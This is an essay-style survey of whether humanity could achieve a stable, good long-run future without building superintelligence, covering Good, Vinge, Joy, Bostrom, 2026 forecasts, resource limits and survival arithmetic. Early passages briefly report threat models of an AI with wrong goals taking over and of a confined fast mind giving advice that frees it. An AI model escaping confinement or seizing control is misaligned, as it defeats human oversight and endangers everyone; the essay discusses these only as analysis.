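# Whether humanity could reach a stable, good long-run future without superintelligence

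## What the question means and why it is asked now

Many writers on the long-run future expect that people will either wipe themselves out or create minds far more capable than their own, which will then remake the world. Much less attention goes to a third possibility, in which people avoid destroying themselves, keep charge of their own affairs, and live reasonably well for centuries or longer without creating such minds. Its chances depend on what technology allows, whether rival states and companies can refrain from building something that would give them an advantage, and what a good future has to contain. For most of the past sixty years superintelligence looked remote, but by November 2026 a number of forecasters who follow the field closely thought machines might take over AI research within about a year.

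### The basic terms

A superintelligence is a mind, usually a machine, that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. A program that beats everyone at chess does not qualify, since it can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires less, and people use the term loosely. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines it more precisely as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. Tool AI lacks that combination and does bounded tasks under human direction. A world without superintelligence could therefore still have very powerful software, for medicine and scientific research, for example.

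The singularity is the abrupt change in human affairs that some people expect when minds more capable than ours appear. "Pre-singularity" means before that change.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives two examples of existential catastrophes that humanity survives: a totalitarian world regime that never falls, and an AI with the wrong goals that takes over but conserves some humans, much as people conserve giant pandas. By the same definition, a comfortable human world that never became much more than the present one might also count as a catastrophe, if something vastly better had been within reach.

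The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single highest level of decision-making that can prevent threats to its own rule. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. The idea matters because if humanity decides not to build superintelligence, someone may have to enforce that decision everywhere, for a very long time.

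### How two outcomes became the standard picture

The idea that machines might displace people is about as old as the computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and eventually take control.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.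 His reasoning supports the idea that each improvement could lead to another, but it doesn't establish how fast that would happen or when it would stop. Good nevertheless began his abstract by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but later writers kept the argument.

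Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He thought superhuman intelligence could come from computers, large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human intellect. Banning AI research might therefore not prevent it, because a society could still create superhuman minds by improving its own members.

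Vinge also explained why he thought nobody could stop it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one ensures that someone else gets it first. Physical confinement would fail because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to think up advice that incidentally set it free. Strict built-in rules would make the machine less capable than rivals without them, and competition would favour the rivals. Only the first argument bears on whether people could decline to build the machine at all, since the other two assume that someone has built it. That argument rests on incentives, and the prohibitions Vinge mentions come from fiction.

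Vinge allowed that the technology might not work. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might have fallen short of a brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. Hardware performance would then level off, and people would live through an apparent golden age that was also an end of progress. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) returned to such futures but still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

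Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, made this a public debate about which technologies people should choose to develop. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, singled out robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because their products could copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. He also feared that individuals and small groups could use these technologies, which need knowledge more than rare materials or large plants. He considered leaving Earth but doubted that people would leave their problems behind. He also considered defensive shields, but judged that the side effects of developing them would be at least as dangerous as the things they guarded against. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

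Joy's evidence that people can give up a dangerous technology was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without preconditions, followed by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted the comparison was imperfect. Robotics and genetics are far more commercial than those weapons were, and inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from legitimate work inside private companies on an unprecedented scale. The precedent shows that a great power can renounce a weapon it has decided it is better off without, but it is much weaker evidence that companies and states will renounce something they expect to profit from.

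The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the developments were inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. Unlike Joy, both Kurzweil, who was optimistic, and Vinge, who was worried, believed the developments were coming.

Philosophers later considered a wider range of futures. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted them into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In a plateau, technology levels off before the human condition is fundamentally different. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, complained that many writers contrast a future that humanity chooses only with extinction or AI takeover. They leave out what he calls an evolutionary future, which competition produces and almost no one would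 have chosen. A recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the future will be weirder than that*, still describes just two plausible futures, a radically strange world made by superintelligence and a world in which AI progress slows. Progress could slow because it hits a natural limit or because civilisation chooses to stop, and these call for very different plans.

### Three ways of not having superintelligence

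Humanity could have a future without a transition driven by superintelligence if the technology never works, if people decide never to build it, or if they delay it for a very long time.

Häggström (2026), in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, draws nearly the same distinctions. He lists a technical obstacle severe enough to make AI capabilities level off, an alignment problem (giving an AI goals in line with human values) that turns out to be much easier than expected, and a moratorium that holds either indefinitely or until developers can guarantee safety. Easy alignment is a way of surviving superintelligence, so it falls outside this question. The two kinds of moratorium need separate treatment, because a permanent one must never fail, while a temporary one only has to last long enough for developers to make that guarantee.

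If superintelligence can never be built, nobody has to do anything to prevent it, though nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would remain, and a good outcome might still take a great deal of steering. Permanently refusing to build it when it is possible is much more demanding, because somebody stands to gain by building it, and each generation has to renew the decision or inherit institutions strong enough to enforce it. Delay requires the same control for a limited period, plus some way of deciding when that period is over.

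Bostrom's technological completion conjecture suggests how hard it would be to refuse superintelligence permanently. It holds that if research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could give. Bostrom allowed that this might be false. Some capability might be consistent with physics but too hard to develop however long people tried, as would be the case if AI technology failed. Or people might never develop something they could have had, even while the rest of science carried on, as permanent refusal would require. A long delay is compatible with the conjecture, which sets no date.

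In practice, these could combine. Häggström imagines an obstacle that delays superintelligence until 2070, giving researchers decades to solve alignment. He also imagines developers who could have overcome either a technical obstacle or heavy regulation but give up when they face both. In such cases, technical difficulty helps delay or prevent superintelligence, so a fairly weak agreement might be enough.

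### How near superintelligence looks in November 2026

When Vinge gave his talk in 2007, it was reasonable to suppose that the technology might fail, but it is much less so now. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recently studied the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. HeadTopics' report *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* ("a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year") gives the central estimate as 1.9 times. If AI accounts for 80% of that 0.9 increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. That looks like an early and partial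 form of the loop Good described. However, the estimate concerns tasks with clear scoring, and METR could not publish part of the data behind it.

Other evidence comes from mathematics. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that on 21 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Mathematicians are still checking the proof, although *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (ETV Bharat, 2026) already describes the problem as solved. The case for rapid progress does not depend on this proof. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and OpenAI Foundation board member, points to hundreds of mathematical results that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month.

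Forecasts have moved accordingly. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, previously gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They published in a hurry and say their modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusion. HeadTopics reported that Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one third and wants companies to pause some capabilities work. By 19 November the defence press was covering the subject too. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*,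 reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

Others are more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, surveyed the new predictions in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if developers did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to such a researcher by the end of 2028. In March 2025, Aguirre cited predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus that gave AGI, by some definition, a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five.

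The forecasts vary partly because they concern different events. The Metaculus predictions are about AGI and Christiano's estimate is about superintelligence, whereas a superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at one kind of work. Another reason is that the Metaculus figures predate METR's estimate. Mowshowitz also notes that small changes in how fast an exponential process accelerates greatly change when it reaches a given point.

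People disagree more substantively about what gains in mathematics and scored tasks imply for everything else. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, thinks models no longer lack intelligence and that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Someone who expects slower progress can accept that list and reply that experiments take time and know-how is often hard to write down.

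Sceptics can also point to failed predictions. Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge himself reported the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Häggström points out that steep growth curves tend to level off eventually, but he sees no strong reason to expect it soon. AI could take over much of AI research and still stall short of superintelligence. But even Mowshowitz, who thinks some forecasters are overreacting, calls it a clear mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance. Anyone who wants a future without superintelligence would therefore be unwise to count on the technology failing. The remaining options are to refuse to build it or to delay it. Wang, whose laboratory is racing to build superintelligence, says that the path is "not inevitable" and calls it lazy thinking to believe otherwise.

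### The main positions

Some people think a lasting human future without superintelligence is both feasible and desirable. Joy, for example, wanted people to give up the dangerous technologies and find outlets for their creative energy other than perpetual economic growth. Others think such a future is feasible only as a waiting period. Aguirre comes close to this view. He proposes that we not build more powerful systems now, but allows that humanity as a whole may later choose to build them once it knows how to do so safely. Vinge's argument from competition implies that a future without superintelligence would be unstable. Assadi extends this worry to rivalry in general, which could lead people to an outcome almost none of them wanted, with or without superintelligence. Still others grant that a human future could be stable but consider it a tragic waste, because humanity would have permanently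 given up most of what it might have become.

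## Which human futures could stay stable

Whether a human future could last depends partly on the kind of future. A world that keeps the technology of 2026 faces different objections from one whose medicine, energy supply and politics keep changing for ten thousand years, so a sound argument against one may not apply to the other.

### What a destination has to satisfy

At a minimum, a stable, good future requires a yearly risk of destruction that is low and does not rise, because even a small risk adds up over centuries. Most people must have decent lives. They must also be able to notice and correct their mistakes, and the resources they live on must last as long as they do.

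What counts as a decent life depends on whose lives matter. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, note that some ethical theories value total welfare across the population, while others look at the average or give priority to the worst off. They also consider animals. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, and Baum and colleagues think it plausible that factory farming causes enough suffering to make the total value of the present world negative. If so, a society that kept the world as it was in 2012 would have preserved a moral disaster. Even for readers who disagree about animals, the same argument applies to slavery, which many past societies would have chosen to make permanent. The risk of making such wrongs permanent is the main reason to want a future that can correct its mistakes.

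The conditions can conflict. A government that watches everyone might keep risk low but silence the critics who would have found its errors. An open society that can revise any decision can also revise its decision not to build superintelligence. The ability to correct mistakes matters most to people who see a human future as a stage on the way to something else, as in proposals for a "viatopia" (a way-station from which many good futures remain reachable) or a "long reflection" on what to aim for.

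### Ways of lasting

A civilisation could last by staying in one state, repeating a cycle, or changing indefinitely within limits. Mathematicians call a state or pattern an "attractor" if a system tends towards it from many different starting points. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is at an attractor, because it rolls back when pushed. A pencil balanced on its tip is also in a fixed state, but the slightest push ends it. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would be like the pencil if one violation gave the violator an unbeatable advantage. It would be more like the marble if inspectors caught most violations early and other countries could undo the damage.

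A society could be stable in some ways but not others. Technology might level off, for example, while governments and moral views keep changing. A stable state might also exist without people ever reaching it, since history runs only once, from wherever the world happens to start.

A fixed state is the easiest to describe, but it leaves no room to correct mistakes. In a cycle, each collapse deprives many people of decent lives and brings another risk of extinction. Change within limits could meet all the conditions, but something would have to keep the limits in place.

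Bostrom observes that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually stop changing or start repeating itself, so change within fixed limits can't go on forever without repetition. This hardly matters in practice because, as he also points out, humans have existed for only about two hundred thousand years, far too short a time to have run through the possible conditions of human life. Biological evolution has gone on for more than three billion years without reaching a stable state.

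### Vinge's three scenarios

In his 2007 talk, Vinge began with a world he called the Age of Failed Dreams, in which programmers never learn to write software that exploits the available hardware. Big automation projects fail, customers lose interest in faster machines, and hardware stagnates even though no physical barrier prevents further progress. That premise now looks implausible, but the futures he derived from it require only that superintelligence be absent, so they also describe worlds in which people refuse to build it.

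Vinge called his bleakest scenario A Return to MADness, after mutually assured destruction, the policy by which nuclear powers deter each other with the threat of annihilation. In this scenario, environmental stress drives nations back to that policy, and it fails on one "bad afternoon". Humanity falls back to the Stone Age and gradually dwindles to extinction. Vinge was sceptical of some well-known claims about nuclear winter, but he thought the effects of a full nuclear exchange were very uncertain. He could think of no other threat that so many talented people were explicitly working to make more destructive.

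In Vinge's Golden Age scenario, the population settles peacefully at around 3 billion, with a high standard of living for everyone. It is unclear whether a falling population would stop at that level. Power and population then rise slightly over a very long time. Vinge was optimistic because he thought people who have hope, information and communication quickly start behaving more wisely than their elites. He also wanted research into longer, healthier lives, because someone who expects to be alive in 500 years has a personal stake in what happens by then. The Golden Age would leave time for gentle experiments with population size and lifespan, so it is closer to change within limits than to a fixed state. Vinge expected that after 20,000 or 50,000 years humanity would become something greater without a singularity.

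Vinge nevertheless feared that the Wheel of Time, a series of disasters and recoveries of varying size, was much more plausible. He argued that Earth and nature keep changing, that human technology can cause terrible destruction, and that a megadisaster will happen sooner or later even with the best planning. Occasional failures would therefore be enough to turn the Golden Age into the Wheel of Time. This worry is reasonable, but Vinge did not estimate how often such disasters would occur. He admitted that we know almost nothing about such cycles, except that the worst disasters could probably kill everyone.

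His remedy was to found self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. Humanity has only one civilisation to learn from, and it can't safely discover which risks are deadly by trying them. Many separate settlements could compare their histories, much as medical researchers compare thousands of patients, and civilisation could survive a disaster on Earth. But the settlements would also be much harder to inspect, which is a problem if the plan depends on nobody building a superintelligence.

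### How long a cycle could go on

Bostrom doubts that collapse and recovery could repeat indefinitely. For the cycle to continue, its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone, and no civilisation could ever learn to counteract it. He expects the cycle to end in extinction, a stable global civilisation or a posthuman one.

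He also finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people survive but can never rebuild from. Baum and colleagues are less confident. They expect survivors to recover farming in most cases, because improved crops and books about growing them would still be around. The return of industry is more doubtful, because it developed independently only once, in Britain. The Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans had advanced learning and large trading networks but never industrialised. The easiest coal, oil and ores would also be gone, though survivors could use water power and mine ruined cities for metal. Baum and colleagues tentatively judge that industry, once lost, is about as likely to return as not. They also expect each new civilisation to be smaller than the last, mainly because of depleted fossil fuels.

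The Wheel of Time could therefore gradually stop. People might farm for thousands of years without machines. That future would not include superintelligence and would perhaps be fairly stable, but not many people would choose it.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years. Each society starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for a while, then starts again with a fraction of the original stock.

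In a scenario called Ouroboros, a society starts with a stock of 800 units and uses 1.3 a year, so the stock lasts about 615 years. After 70 dormant years, the society restarts with 280 units, or 35% of the original stock, which last about another 215 years. It collapses about twice in the millennium and is active for about 87% of the time.

Only two of the ten futures, Golden Age (which shares a name with Vinge's scenario) and Out of Eden, never collapse in the simulation. They couldn't have, because Blanco and colleagues set both resource depletion and the rate of disasters to zero in those two cases. Living with the Land, a supposedly low-impact society, is active only 38% of the time, largely because Blanco and colleagues gave it the highest depletion rate of all. They acknowledge that the values they assign to different forms of government are assumptions rather than observations, so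 we can't use the simulation to judge which futures are likely.

The model does show how sensitive the outcomes are to certain assumptions. In most scenarios that involve collapse, the depletion rate and the share of resources recovered afterward matter most, and near certain thresholds a small change in either has a large effect. Blanco and colleagues suggest that using fewer resources may be at least as important for avoiding collapse as reducing existential hazards. However, every collapse in their model ends in recovery, so it leaves out extinction, the main reason to worry about those hazards. A safer lesson is that a society living off a finite stock will run out of it, however wisely it is governed, unless it switches to renewable resources.

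Even these results stop at 1,000 years. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), the earlier study that supplied the ten scenarios, suggests that rapid-growth futures may inevitably collapse over longer periods. According to the paper, its method might extend to 10,000 years if geological change were added, but not to a million.

### Carrying on much as now

Perhaps the present world could simply continue. Baum and colleagues call such futures status quo trajectories. Civilisation can change along these trajectories, as long as neither its state nor its underlying trends change radically and a present-day observer would still broadly recognise it. A world of either 9.5 billion or 13.5 billion people in 2100 would qualify. Baum and colleagues concede that the boundary is fuzzy, since one could dispute whether today's civilisation continues that of even 20 or 30 years ago.

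Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and major extinction events have been frequent enough that civilisation in its present form would probably not survive a billion years. Farming and industry have already transformed human life, and the current speed of change suggests that another transformation is coming relatively soon. They allow that civilisation may be more resilient than it looks, or that radical breakthroughs and space travel may be hard to achieve. But they think people are at least as likely to overestimate the durability of the status quo they live in as to underestimate it.

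The Sun would not prevent a human future lasting 10,000 years, or even a million. For the coming centuries, the argument that matters is the one from rapid change. It gives us good reason to doubt that the world of 2100 or 2200 will look like ours, but much weaker reason to doubt that people will still be in charge of it. The technologies that Baum and colleagues expect might transform civilisation include biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and a society could adopt some of these while refusing others.

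### Bostrom's case against a plateau

Bostrom describes four families of futures: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. The plateau sounds most like a stable, good future without superintelligence, but his posthuman category is surprisingly wide. He calls a condition posthuman if it has any one of several features, including a population above one trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or psychological suffering becoming rare. The other qualifying features are large numbers of people with mental abilities far beyond the current human maximum, near-complete control over what most people see and hear most of the time, or any change as profound as these.

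By this definition, Vinge's Golden Age would become posthuman if its medical research succeeded well enough, even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. So would a world that cured most misery. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom's argument against a plateau and still hope for a human future without superintelligence.

Bostrom's argument begins with his technological completion conjecture, that continued research eventually yields every important capability. He doesn't think it matters much in the long run which projects get funding now, because a neglected capability may arrive by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and knowledge may make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

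He considers a plateau at today's level particularly implausible, because it would mean that we have just reached the final human condition during a period of exceptionally rapid change. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100 than when he was writing. He also lists foreseeable advances in virtual reality, surveillance, medicine and the control of mood. He asks sceptics whether they doubt that these are feasible or only that they will come soon, since advances that take 200 years, or even 10,000, would still come.

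A plateau somewhat above today's level avoids these problems, but something has to stop progress there. Bostrom considers three possible causes. One is that natural laws might make further progress impossible, but he sees no fundamental physical obstacle to a posthuman condition.

Progress might instead become too difficult. A long series of solvable problems would only delay a posthuman condition. Progress would stop permanently only if the necessary systems were so complex and intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously, citing the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that safety mechanisms often add complexity and so create new ways to fail. But biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route to a posthuman condition would all have to meet such a barrier, which Bostrom finds unlikely.

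The remaining possibility is that people decide to stop, or that their institutions and attitudes have this effect without anyone intending it. Bostrom raises four difficulties:

- Enough people have to become unwilling to continue, against what looks like an inexorable process of research and innovation.
- The decision has to hold everywhere, leaving no country or underground movement able to carry on.
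- Nobody may overturn it, even over tens of thousands of years.
- The means of achieving all this must not themselves create a posthuman condition, as mind control or a surveillance system that steers human development might.

Permanent refusal needs an answer to each of these serious difficulties, but they are not equally serious for every kind of refusal. Bostrom asks what could halt technological development in general, whereas refusing superintelligence means halting only one part of it. People might agree to that far more readily, since they could keep the medicine and the cheap energy. But a partial halt may be harder to maintain. If the rest of science continues, computers and knowledge of the brain keep improving, and superintelligence gets easier to build every decade. A general halt would at least stop this process, which is the mechanism behind the completion conjecture.

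Even if the conjecture holds, humanity could know how to build a superintelligence and still not build one. Bostrom himself notes that obtaining a capability doesn't mean that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. This is some comfort, but a capability is much harder to leave unused if one laboratory could use it in secret than if using it takes a whole country's cooperation.

His fourth difficulty is the least convincing as it stands. Worldwide surveillance wouldn't by itself produce a trillion people or lives of 500 years, so it counts as posthuman only if one considers the change equally profound. The better objection to worldwide surveillance is that life under it might not be decent.

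### Whether leaving is only a matter of time

Bostrom also argues more generally that the longer the period, the less likely civilisation is to stay within the narrow band he calls the human condition. If a pattern of recurrent collapse has some chance of being broken in every period, he says, it will eventually end with probability one, unless that chance falls to zero quickly enough. He thinks a similar argument applies to plateaus.

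This is mathematically correct, and the exception is important. Suppose that a civilisation still within the human range at the start of year *t* has a chance *p*ₜ of leaving it during that year. The probability of staying through year *n* is then (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). As long as no single year makes leaving certain, there is some chance of staying forever exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … is finite. If the yearly chance falls too slowly, leaving is therefore certain eventually, even if the chance keeps falling forever. The figures below are assumed for illustration, and all three cases start at about 0.1% a year.

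| Yearly chance of leaving | Still there after 1,000 years | Still there after 10,000 years | Never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Equals 1/(1,000 + *t*) in year *t* | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Halves every 200 years | 76% | 75% | 75% |

A small yearly chance of leaving a stable state makes leaving it eventually certain only if that chance doesn't shrink fast enough. Whether it would shrink depends on institutions and technology, and can't be settled by mathematics alone. Bostrom gives several reasons why the yearly risk of extinction might decline after a critical few centuries. By then, superintelligent planning might guide civilisation, people might have spread to other planets, and any new technology that was going to cause disaster might already have done so.

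A human future can't rely on superintelligent planning. Settling other planets would help with survival. But a civilisation that refuses to build superintelligence can't wait for the danger of its invention to pass, because someone could always still build it. The chance of that happening will fall only if detection improves, or the desire to build it fades, faster than the task gets easier.

The chance of staying stable also depends on the time horizon. If the risk of leaving the human range were a constant 0.01% a year, again only an illustration, a civilisation would have a 90% chance of remaining within it for 1,000 years and a 37% chance for 10,000. Those odds are respectable for a plan that aims at a thousand good years, but poor for one meant to last forever. If people flourished for 5,000 years and then deliberately chose to become something else, few who wanted a human future would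 consider that a failure.

Bostrom concedes that a plateau might last longer than recurrent collapse, because a plateau is compatible with complete stasis. For example, a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control might preserve the status quo. This concession weakens his case, because such a system could push the yearly chance of leaving the plateau close to zero. It is also in tension with his suggestion that worldwide surveillance might amount to a posthuman condition.

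Bostrom's one example of a stable future is little help to people who want a pleasant one, because its stability depends on giving up the ability to correct mistakes, and probably much of what makes life decent. To answer him fully, they would need a system that prevents superintelligence nearly as well but leaves people free to change almost everything else. He doesn't show that such a system is impossible, but nobody has yet shown that one would work.

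### The material budget

Economic growth is the feature of modern life that most clearly has to end. Output that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would increase by a factor of about 10^86. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to support about a million times today's world economy.

One possible reply is that economic value isn't a physical quantity. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, notes that GDP could keep rising without using more energy or materials, for example through trade in online services. That might work for a while, but for a hundred centuries people would have to find each century's services about seven times as valuable as the last century's, even though the services used roughly the same amount of matter.

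Growth in energy use would have to end much sooner, because nearly all the energy people use turns into heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that if energy use grew by about 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Replacing fossil fuels would not prevent this, since nuclear power also produces waste heat.

Waste heat from human energy use is negligible today. World energy use in 2022 came to about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts for the greenhouse effect that people have added. But if energy use grew by 1% a year, waste heat would equal the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 240 watts per square metre, in about 870 years. At 2% growth, it would take about 440 years. In the simple energy-balance model that Balbi and Lingam use, average temperatures would have risen by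 more than 50°C by that point. Cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay that point by only about 230 years at 1% growth.

A constant level of energy use is a completely different matter. Suppose, for illustration, that the 3 billion people of Vinge's Golden Age each use 10 kilowatts continuously, counting industry, transport and farming as well as homes. That is about four times today's world average per person. Their total would be:

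3 × 10⁹ people × 10⁴ watts = 3 × 10¹³ watts

These people would use about one and a half times as much energy as the world used in 2022. That is less than 0.02% of the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Even if all their energy came from nuclear power, the waste heat would warm the planet by only about 0.02°C.

Collecting that much sunlight would take about 750,000 square kilometres of solar panels, which is roughly the area of Turkey, or half of one per cent of the world's land. This assumes that ordinary panels in reasonably sunny places deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre. People would also have to store energy and replace worn-out panels indefinitely.

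A lasting civilisation would need materials as well as energy. Baum and colleagues warn that modern farming will largely deplete the accessible reserves of phosphorus, an essential fertiliser, so people would have to recover it from waste. Pueyo argues that with sufficiently advanced technology a shortage of minerals becomes a shortage of energy, because people with enough energy can recover materials scattered through the environment. He means the technology of a superintelligent economy, so people without one would have to develop good recycling themselves, perhaps with the help of tool AI. They would have plenty of energy for it, since doubling everyone's allowance to 20 kilowatts would still take less than 0.04% of the sunlight.

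Physical limits therefore rule out endless growth but allow billions of people to live comfortably for a very long time. Vinge and Bostrom disagree with the optimists mainly about whether people could reach such a world and stay there. Vinge doubted that people could keep avoiding disasters, and Bostrom doubts that they could all agree to stop at a certain point and keep to the agreement.

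## How low the risk must be for a civilisation to last

We can calculate how rare the disasters that Vinge feared would have to be for a civilisation to last any given length of time. To last thousands of years, it would need a risk far below most estimates of today's risk, including those that leave out AI.

### The arithmetic of survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something destroys a civilisation which has survived so far. If the hazard rate at time *t* is *h*(*t*), the probability *S* of surviving until time *T* is

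*S*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *h*(*t*) d*t*)

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call this total the cumulative risk. If the hazard rate is constant, the formula becomes *S* = e^(−*hT*), which is close to the product of each year's chance of survival.

To have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, a civilisation can face a cumulative risk of at most about 0.105, because e^(−0.105) is about 0.9. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is about 0.1% a century, or 1 in 95,000 a year.

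| Goal | Highest constant risk per century |
|---|---|
| 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years | 6.7% |
| 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years | 1% |
| 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years | 0.7% |
| 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years | 0.1% |
| 90% chance of lasting a million years | 0.001% |

A civilisation's chance of lasting depends on its total risk across all centuries, so one century can be dangerous if the others are safe enough. But under the 10,000-year goal, a single century at 9% risk would use up about nine-tenths of the total allowed, and the remaining 99 centuries would have to average about 0.01% each.

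### Risks run every year and risks run once

State risks are dangers that last as long as the condition that causes them. For example, the chance that a large asteroid hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029, because there is another year for it to happen. Step risks, also called transition risks, come from passing through a change, and how long the change takes may make little difference to the danger. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

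Transition risks multiply the survival formula by a separate factor for each change:

*S* = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ) × exp(−∫*h* d*t*)

Suppose a civilisation has to pass through ten dangerous transitions, each with a 5% chance of destroying it. If it faces no other risks, its chance of surviving is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 90% chance, it would need to reduce the risk from each transition to about 1%. Nobody knows how many such transitions lie ahead, or whether one of them carries a risk far above 5%, as Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis suggests it might.

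The *State vs. step risk* entry infers that transitions cause most existential risk, because people cause most of it and natural risks are typically state risks. That doesn't follow, because human-caused risks can be state risks too. People built the world's nuclear arsenals, and the danger of nuclear war recurs every year that the arsenals exist. A widespread ability to engineer pathogens would also be a lasting source of risk, even if the research that led to it was brief.

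The mixture determines whether stopping technological progress would make people safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's analysis, if risk depends on the level of technology and never reaches zero, permanent stagnation makes an eventual catastrophe certain. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to relive the nuclear standoffs of the past century, and with enough repetitions one would presumably go wrong. If risk instead comes only from developing new technologies, complete stagnation is the safest path.

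Refusing to build superintelligence avoids perhaps the most dangerous transition, but leaves a state risk, the chance each year that someone breaks the prohibition.

### What nature contributes

Extinction from natural causes is the only risk with a long record. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used that record to estimate an upper limit on the risk without listing every natural danger.

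If nature has a constant chance *μ* of wiping out humanity each year, the probability that humans survive 200,000 years, a cautious estimate of our species' age, is (1 − *μ*)^200,000. That probability is about one in a million if *μ* is 1 in 14,000, and one in ten if *μ* is 1 in 87,000. Since humans have survived that long, Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the genus *Homo*, which has lasted about two million years, gives a bound of 1 in 870,000, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt.

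The evidence could be biased, because nobody would be around to record humanity's extinction. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors considered this bias and judged it unlikely to change their bounds, which also agree with the extinction rates of other mammals.

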